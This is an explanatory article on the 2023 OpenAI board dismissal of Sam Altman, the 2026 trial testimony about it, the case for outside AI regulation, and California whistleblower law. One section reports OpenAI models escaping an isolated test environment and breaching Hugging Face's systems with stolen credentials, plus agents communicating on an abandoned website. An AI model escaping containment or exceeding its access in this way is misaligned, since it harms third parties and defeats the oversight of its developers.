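# The OpenAI board crisis as an argument for outside AI regulation and whistleblower law

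## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and how far was it about safety?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was reinstated five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode is now a standard example in arguments about how to govern frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later cited it as evidence that such companies cannot be left to police themselves.

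The argument is about self-governance, in which a company's own board, policies and voluntary promises control its conduct and no outside body can compel it. Critics want binding outside oversight, in which the law sets duties and a public authority that the company cannot dismiss enforces them. Many also want whistleblower protection, meaning laws that forbid employers to punish or silence workers for reporting specified wrongs to specified recipients. OpenAI is a useful test of self-governance because its founders took it unusually seriously and built it into the company's legal form.

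### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. The research turned out to need far more money than donors would give, so OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $10 billion in the subsidiary in 2023. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole structure and could dismiss the chief executive.

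*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms investing in technology start-ups normally buy preferred shares, insist on board seats and use them to influence who runs the company. OpenAI's board instead governed a nonprofit, which has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's directors answer to its mission, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of their main jobs (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). McCauley testified that she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist pressure from investors, but said the structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

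In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

### Five days in November

Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, in a meeting without Brockman. The company announced that after a review the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job, and that it had lost confidence in him. The directors also removed Brockman as chair. They wanted him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only member of management who had known beforehand.

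According to Fan and Nguyen, news outlets were reporting by Saturday that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back. On Sunday the directors instead replaced Murati, who had by then started working for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

The matter was decided on Monday, when Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research lab, and OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. Fan and Nguyen put the number of signatures that day at nearly 670 out of 700 employees. Bloomberg's later figure, relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), is more than 700 out of about 770. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier. The threat was credible because,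 according to the letter, Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had a job for every OpenAI employee who wanted one. The directors still had all their legal powers, but the employees the company depended on could move to its largest investor with little to lose.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and on Wednesday he and Brockman were back as chief executive and president. The new initial board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, as chair, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at first, but Altman regained his in March 2024.

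### What the witnesses said under oath

For more than two years the public could judge the dismissal only from one short statement, press leaks and a few interviews. Much better evidence came out in spring 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its main early donor. He had sued Altman, Brockman and the company for turning a charity into a business. To attack Altman's honesty, Musk's lawyers called as witnesses, or played recordings of, several people involved in the 2023 dismissal.

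Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and candour and to his resistance to the board's oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She also cited his manipulation of board processes and complaints that two of his senior managers had brought to the directors. She said it began when Sutskever confided his worries to her. Sutskever confirmed on the stand that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about the problem for about a year. He said he later changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

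McCauley sorted the directors' complaints into three "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and what senior leaders were telling the board. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) gives the most pointed example. After Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, Altman reportedly misled another director into thinking that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If that is right, Altman was using false information to try to change the membership of the board that supervised him.

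The directors also had no notice of ChatGPT's public launch in November 2022. Toner said she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that all its members had objected. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

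Two incidents come closer to safety in the ordinary sense. Both involve the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was meant to approve certain models before release. In the first, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to users in India before the deployment safety board had approved it. TechCrunch's report lists this release among the red flags for the directors. The failure was at least partly Microsoft's.

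The second incident is about Altman himself. Murati testified that he told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, which describes the safety board as internal. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who then headed the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The New Yorker has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it with no safety review at all. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, told the jury that if Molo's facts were true, no board could accept such conduct,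 even if the model proved safe.

Murati denied that safety was her complaint against Altman, according to Business Insider's courtroom report, which Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reproduces at length. She said her complaint was "about Sam creating chaos," because he told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) also reports her complaint about contradictory statements, and adds that she still wanted him to remain chief executive. In November 2023 she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the dismissal, and she feared that the company was about to fall apart.

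Murati is probably the most useful witness. Unlike Toner and McCauley, who were defending their own decision, she worked to reverse the dismissal, so she had little reason to exaggerate the case for it, although she now runs a competing company. She supports the directors on the facts about Altman's candour but contradicts the claim that fear of a dangerous model drove the complaints.

### OpenAI's reply

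OpenAI has maintained since March 2024 that safety was not the reason for the dismissal. After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the directors dismissed Altman because their trust in him had broken down. WilmerHale found that they had not acted out of worry about whether the products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.

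WilmerHale also criticised how the directors dismissed Altman. They had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) records that Taylor told reporters the old board had acted in good faith.

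Taylor and Summers relied on these findings in May 2024, when they replied in The Economist to an article Toner and McCauley had published there. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They played down the complaint about ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) also quotes this remark.

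WilmerHale's findings count heavily against the popular version of the story, in which the directors stopped, or tried to stop, some alarming piece of research. Nothing that came out at the trial supports that version either. The findings do much less to undermine what Toner and McCauley said. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons, and the reason in that statement was a lack of candour towards the board. The list of things that did not motivate the directors includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the directors themselves. Altman's openness with Taylor and Summers in 2024 also tells us little about how he had dealt with their predecessors.

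OpenAI published only a summary of the WilmerHale report, and the two directors who oversaw the review got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Neither fact proves bias, but without the full report, nobody outside can check whether WilmerHale examined particular allegations, such as the one about the legal department, and found them false, or found them true but not serious enough.

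In court on 12 May 2026, Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo opened the cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that.

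### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found against Musk because he had sued after the statute of limitations expired. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk called the ground a "technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

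The verdict therefore does not settle the witnesses' accounts of 2023. Musk's claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they were right to dismiss him. OpenAI won the case without a finding that Toner, McCauley or Murati was wrong. The judge had deliberately kept the wider subject of AI safety out of the trial. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes her telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

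### Two different kinds of failure

The evidence from November 2023 fits a breakdown of the board's trust in Altman much better than a dispute over a safety decision. The directors said they could no longer rely on what he told them about any subject, including safety. No witness described anything like a dispute in which managers wanted to release a model, directors thought it too dangerous, and both sides argued from the same facts.

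That second problem is a safety problem even if every model is harmless, because directors who cannot trust their information have no way of knowing whether the models are harmless. The GPT-4 Turbo episode is a small example. Murati could compare Altman's account with Kwon's because she worked alongside both men and knew there was something to ask. Toner and McCauley, as outside directors, would have needed someone like her to tell them.

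## Does the board's failure show that AI companies need binding outside oversight?

Within a week of Altman's return, the legal commentators Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) called meaningful self-regulation "a chimera", especially when it relies on clever corporate forms, in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*. Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who had lost their seats, wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their article, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, whose founders had put a charity in charge for that purpose.

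### How the argument works

The argument starts from the fact that OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it, but depended on the company's leaders for the information they needed to use that power well. McCauley testified in 2026 that she had come to doubt whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", as The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman gave a different account, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

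The directors also could not enforce their decision, because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Lostri and colleagues pointed out that the dismissal nearly backfired by moving Altman from a company with some checks on him to one that would have encouraged him to release models as fast as possible.

The argument for generalizing from OpenAI to other AI companies relies on competition. Companies sometimes have to choose between being careful and selling products, and Lostri and colleagues think commercial pressure usually decides the choice in the long run. They compare AI with cybersecurity, where the US government relied on voluntary frameworks for decades. Most people in the field came to think that approach had failed, because slowing down to design secure software was not profitable.

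The argument must then claim that a public authority lacks the board's weaknesses. Such an authority can demand documents under penalty of law, and its officials keep their jobs when a company's staff revolt. Its rules also bind the company's rivals, so employees cannot escape them by joining one.

Lostri and colleagues wrote when it looked as if the directors had dismissed Altman for moving too fast, and they gave some weight to reports of a letter from OpenAI researchers about a breakthrough called Q*. The later testimony does not support that story. It does support a breakdown of trust, which is still a reason not to rely on boards but is weaker evidence about the role of profit than Toner and McCauley's wording suggests.

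The two articles also differ on whether to regulate AI. Lostri and colleagues expressly left that question open and said only that if society decides to regulate AI, the rules will have to come from government. Toner and McCauley wanted governments to start building those rules at once. Their position requires a further judgement about how dangerous the technology is, which the events in the boardroom cannot settle.

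### What insiders told the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Toner and three other former insiders of AI companies testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Toner (2024) said in her written testimony that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind.

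She answered with two examples from public reporting (reproduced in Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). In the first, Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without the deployment safety board's approval. In the second, which came after she had left the board, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant, the day before a Google event that it knew might upstage it. People inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments. Unlike the dismissal itself, both examples are about companies hurrying to launch, and neither depends on whether Altman was honest.

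Hawley quoted Toner's earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Toner said one of the processes she meant was the deployment safety board. Hawley then read Altman's assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and brings in outside experts before release. Toner said the company could accurately be described that way, but she objected that it alone decided how much testing was enough. She had also heard people at several companies ask for external guardrails to help them slow down. Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed.

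William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years of researching how to understand and control AI systems. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but said it had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour. He wanted outsiders to test models before and after release and to share the results.

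The best evidence that restraint puts companies at a competitive disadvantage came from David Evan Harris, who had worked on safety teams at Facebook and its parent company Meta. He said that Facebook chose in 2018 to show its users fewer viral videos, that TikTok then drew users away, and that Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win them back with similar videos. Harris concluded that AI laws need "shalls rather than mays", because many companies will delay or avoid anything optional. This is a single anecdote about entertainment, from a witness who had helped write two California bills, but it describes a promise that failed even though no one was dishonest.

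The witnesses agreed on the need for law more than on how strict it should be. Toner made six proposals:

- Developers of high-stakes systems should have to disclose their testing, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents.
- Government should fund research on measuring AI and making it safe.
- It should support independent auditors, perhaps with a federal authority to license them.
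- Employees need stronger whistleblower protection.
- Agencies need to hire more technical experts.
- The law should make clear who is liable when AI causes harm.

None of these would by itself let an official stop a release, but Toner also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight for later. Blumenthal and Hawley's draft framework went further and would have required licences for high-risk AI development and created an independent body to enforce the law. It also included rules on watermarking and liability.

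### Could a better board have done the job?

A single dismissal cannot show that every board would fail, and the WilmerHale review faulted the way the directors carried this one out. A board with its own investigators, reports straight from safety staff and a prepared public case for the dismissal would have been better informed and might have kept more of the staff on its side. But employees would still have had a standing job offer from Microsoft, and if they had taken it, the directors would have been left running a company with few staff.

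Some reformers would protect directors from pressure the way Congress protected the heads of certain federal agencies, whom the president could remove only for cause. OpenAI's directors already had much of that protection because investors could not vote them out. The threat of resignations defeated them, and rules about who may dismiss a director don't prevent employees from leaving.

Whether more democratic governance would be a better answer depends on who votes. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed Altman, so directors they elected would probably have reinstated him sooner. Directors chosen by the public could claim to speak for people outside the company, but a legislature would have to pass a law to give them seats that the company could not take away, and that law would itself be a form of binding outside oversight.

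In 2025, California combined a binding outside agreement with internal review. Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. That breach counts against the hope that a better internal body would be enough, though one breach does not show that the committee is useless.

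### Would a regulator do better?

Senator Dick Durbin asked witnesses in 2024 how government could regulate an industry without a team and technology to match. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher formerly at Google, answered that government could fund the research that companies neglect. President Trump made a point similar to Durbin's in September 2026, when he told reporters it was "very hard" to have somebody come in and examine such complex models. Toner's proposals on hiring and auditors also address this lack of expertise. Outside directors face the same problem, usually with fewer staff and no power to compel anyone. Because nobody yet knows which tests are sufficient, the lack of expertise is a better argument against detailed technical standards than against making companies disclose the tests they run.

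Companies can also capture their regulators, and a government can be as secretive as a company. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder. In August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the text because the public must be able to oversee the government's reviewers. If the critics are right, developers are under pressure to follow rules that outsiders cannot read. Legislation would at least make the rules public.

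Opponents of regulation often argue that it would let China catch up. Toner told the senators that this had become an all-purpose excuse. She said China was regulating its own AI sector heavily and was far from overtaking the United States. That description dates from 2024 and has held up less well than her other argument, that light rules need not slow anyone down and may make consumers trust AI more. This second argument is stronger for disclosure requirements than for licences or approvals, which take time. The worry about China clearly influences policy. Newsday reported that Trump called off a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to endanger the American lead. The final order gave the government only 30 days to review a model.

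Laws can also fail politically. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law. A legislature may resist lobbyists no better than a board resists investors. But a governor has to defend a veto in public, and legislators can try again, as California's did the next year with a narrower law, SB 53. OpenAI, by contrast, has never had to publish the full WilmerHale report.

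### What voluntary promises delivered in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had accessed its internal data and credentials. OpenAI then confirmed that two of its models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor, according to Benzinga (2026). Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safety limits reduced. The models escaped an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

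OpenAI's disclosure of the incident and its later actions are points in favour of self-governance. The company had no legal duty to come forward, because the incident fell outside the disclosure rules then in force (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico). By 30 September it had sent incident notices to 100 third parties, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and it later published technical and independent reports.

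Still, OpenAI's announcement came five days after the victim's, and outsiders kept finding more incidents. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated with one another for weeks on an abandoned German website. Later that month, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, people inside the company had already raised concerns that could have prompted an earlier response.

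By then, state officials had begun to use powers that no outside director has. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records about the intrusion. California served its own subpoena and sued on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

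These cases complicate the argument for new AI laws. California is suing under general public nuisance law, so some binding oversight already exists. But the state acted after the damage was done, and officials are still trying to establish what happened. Legal compulsion also has risks. Alabama's subpoena seeks the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, and such a list could discourage other employees from raising concerns.

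The federal government responded with another promise, a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated a draft before the meeting, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

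The accord relies partly on a board-level committee that would review the company's internal reports on its own controls. Toner and McCauley were in much the same position in 2023, judging management by what management told them. The outside evaluators could make a real difference if the companies let them see enough. Two months is too short to tell whether anyone has complied with the accord, which both Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called only a start.

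The US government has started with voluntary commitments before. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress had passed no such regulations for frontier AI, and the companies were signing a new set of promises.

### OpenAI's change of position and the bills in Congress

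OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI lab to ask California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin notes that OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach but leaves out much else, and a company under investigation has obvious reasons to want a say in the rules. Still, OpenAI was conceding that the existing law had missed a serious failure and that its own promises were not a sufficient substitute. In November it told the Associated Press that it wanted "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". This is consistent with Harris's point about Facebook and TikTok,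 since a rule that binds every company does not penalise the careful one.

In August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI to find out whether "federal intervention may be necessary", citing both the India release and Altman's brief removal (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). Trahan has since put forward one of three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

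The three bills differ in how much they would demand of companies. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026) already covered the risk of a model evading its developer's control, but the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It deals most directly with the problem OpenAI's directors described, because the evaluators would not have to wait for the chief executive to tell them what was happening. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

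## What did whistleblower law leave uncovered, and what did California change?

Until government evaluators work inside AI companies, officials will depend largely on employees to tell them about dangers the companies don't disclose. California already protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to stop employees from giving a government agency or a superior information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of the law, or to punish them for doing so.

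The section does not help an employee whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal. In 2024 neither Congress nor California had passed a law that required developers to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to hold the model back if it could. A company could also break its own safety rules without breaking the law. Experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom to advise on frontier AI gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its safety policy. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes their advice to consider protecting a broader range of reports.

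Toner had described the same gap to the Senate in September 2024. In the transcript Hendrix published, she said an employee would have to guess whether a worry about AI was enough of a financial issue to interest the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal securities law. She also said that many worrying practices were legal, so the need for protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Mitchell, the former Google researcher, said she had to teach herself when whistleblowing would breach a confidentiality agreement. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question. Saunders asked for a government contact with the expertise to understand a report and some ability to act on it. He wanted the law to protect people who reported risks to society as well as those who reported suspected violations.

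Toner's remark suggests two remedies. Legislators can protect people who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law, or they can make more of the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers it. California's two bills each did some of both, in different proportions.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts could also keep former employees quiet. Saunders told the senators that he learned on resigning that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in OpenAI. The agreement also barred signers from telling others about it, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

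The threat extended to vested equity, which employees have already earned and which can be worth far more than a salary at a fast-growing start-up. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. Altman responded that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, the publicity led the company to change course without any order from a public authority. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their non-disparagement obligations unless those were mutual.

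In June 2024 Saunders and other current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He later appended it to his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", and that they did not trust special corporate structures to fix the problem. They asked companies for four commitments:

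- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
- They should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They should allow open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
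- They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories addressed companies rather than legislators, so any company that agreed would still have been making a voluntary promise.

The next complaint relied on existing law. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards, and that the agreements had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement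 terms from its departure process.

SEC rules forbid companies to impede people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations, so the whistleblowers could allege that OpenAI had broken the law. But the rules would do little for an employee who wanted to report a dangerous model and had no reason to think that OpenAI had misled investors.

### What SB 1047 would have protected

California legislators were already considering SB 1047 when the employees published their letter. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by quoting the letter.

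The final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used both remedies. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" and hire outside auditors. Employees could have reported violations of those duties, or reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons that a model helped create, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, and other harms of comparable severity.

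The bill defined employees broadly, to include corporate officers as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess or manage the risk of critical harm. They could report to the Attorney General or to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment law, if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Developers could not use terms of employment to stop them.

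Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees, including employees of contractors working on the largest models. Employees could have used it to report, in good faith, a violation of any law, misleading statements about the company's safety protocol, or a failure to tell employees about known risks. The company would have had to update the employee monthly, share each report at least quarterly with directors and officers not implicated in it, and keep the records for seven years.

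Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to regulating models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

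Newsom did not mention whistleblowers, and his main objection hardly applies to the bill's protections for them. Those protections would have covered only employees of a developer of the largest models or one of its contractors, but these employees could have reported a danger from any AI model, including one too small for the bill's other requirements. The protections failed because they were part of a bill that he rejected for other reasons.

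### Who can report what under SB 53

The next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It binds "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an appraisal by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now, since developers have kept training larger models.

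For most employees, the main change is that anyone with reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated its new duties can now report it under section 1102.5. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

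This partly closes the gap that Newsom's experts described, because a large company that ignores its own published safety framework now breaks the law. But the company, not the state, sets the standards in that framework, so if it commits to very little, its employees will have few violations to report.

SB 53 gives a smaller group, the covered employees, the right to report a danger that involves no violation. These employees are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident may therefore not know whether the law protects reporting it.

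The danger must also meet several conditions. It must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
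- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. LawAI objects that the definition excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs a model to carry out, and hundreds of deaths if they occur separately. Unlike the rest of SB 53, the whistleblower chapter covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold.

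### Where reports can go, and what happens to an employer that retaliates

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The law does not cover reports to journalists or the public, so it does not provide the protection the letter requested for employees who go public as a last resort.

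Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and its response. It must share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share an allegation with the officer or director accused. This gives outside directors a source of information about safety that does not depend on the chief executive's candour.

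An employee may use the channel in good faith, which requires only an honest belief. To be protected from retaliation, the employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe", meaning that the facts gave them reasonable grounds for that belief. LawAI notes that someone whose honest belief lacked reasonable grounds could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under the new section.

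Section 1102.5 already barred rules and policies that prevent protected reports, and SB 53 expressly adds contracts. A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making the reports described above, and may not enter into one that prevents a report protected by section 1102.5. This is narrower than a ban on non-disparagement agreements, since a contract that forbade public criticism but allowed reports to the Attorney General would apparently comply. The definition of covered employee does not mention former employees, so it is open to dispute whether the law protects people who have already resigned.

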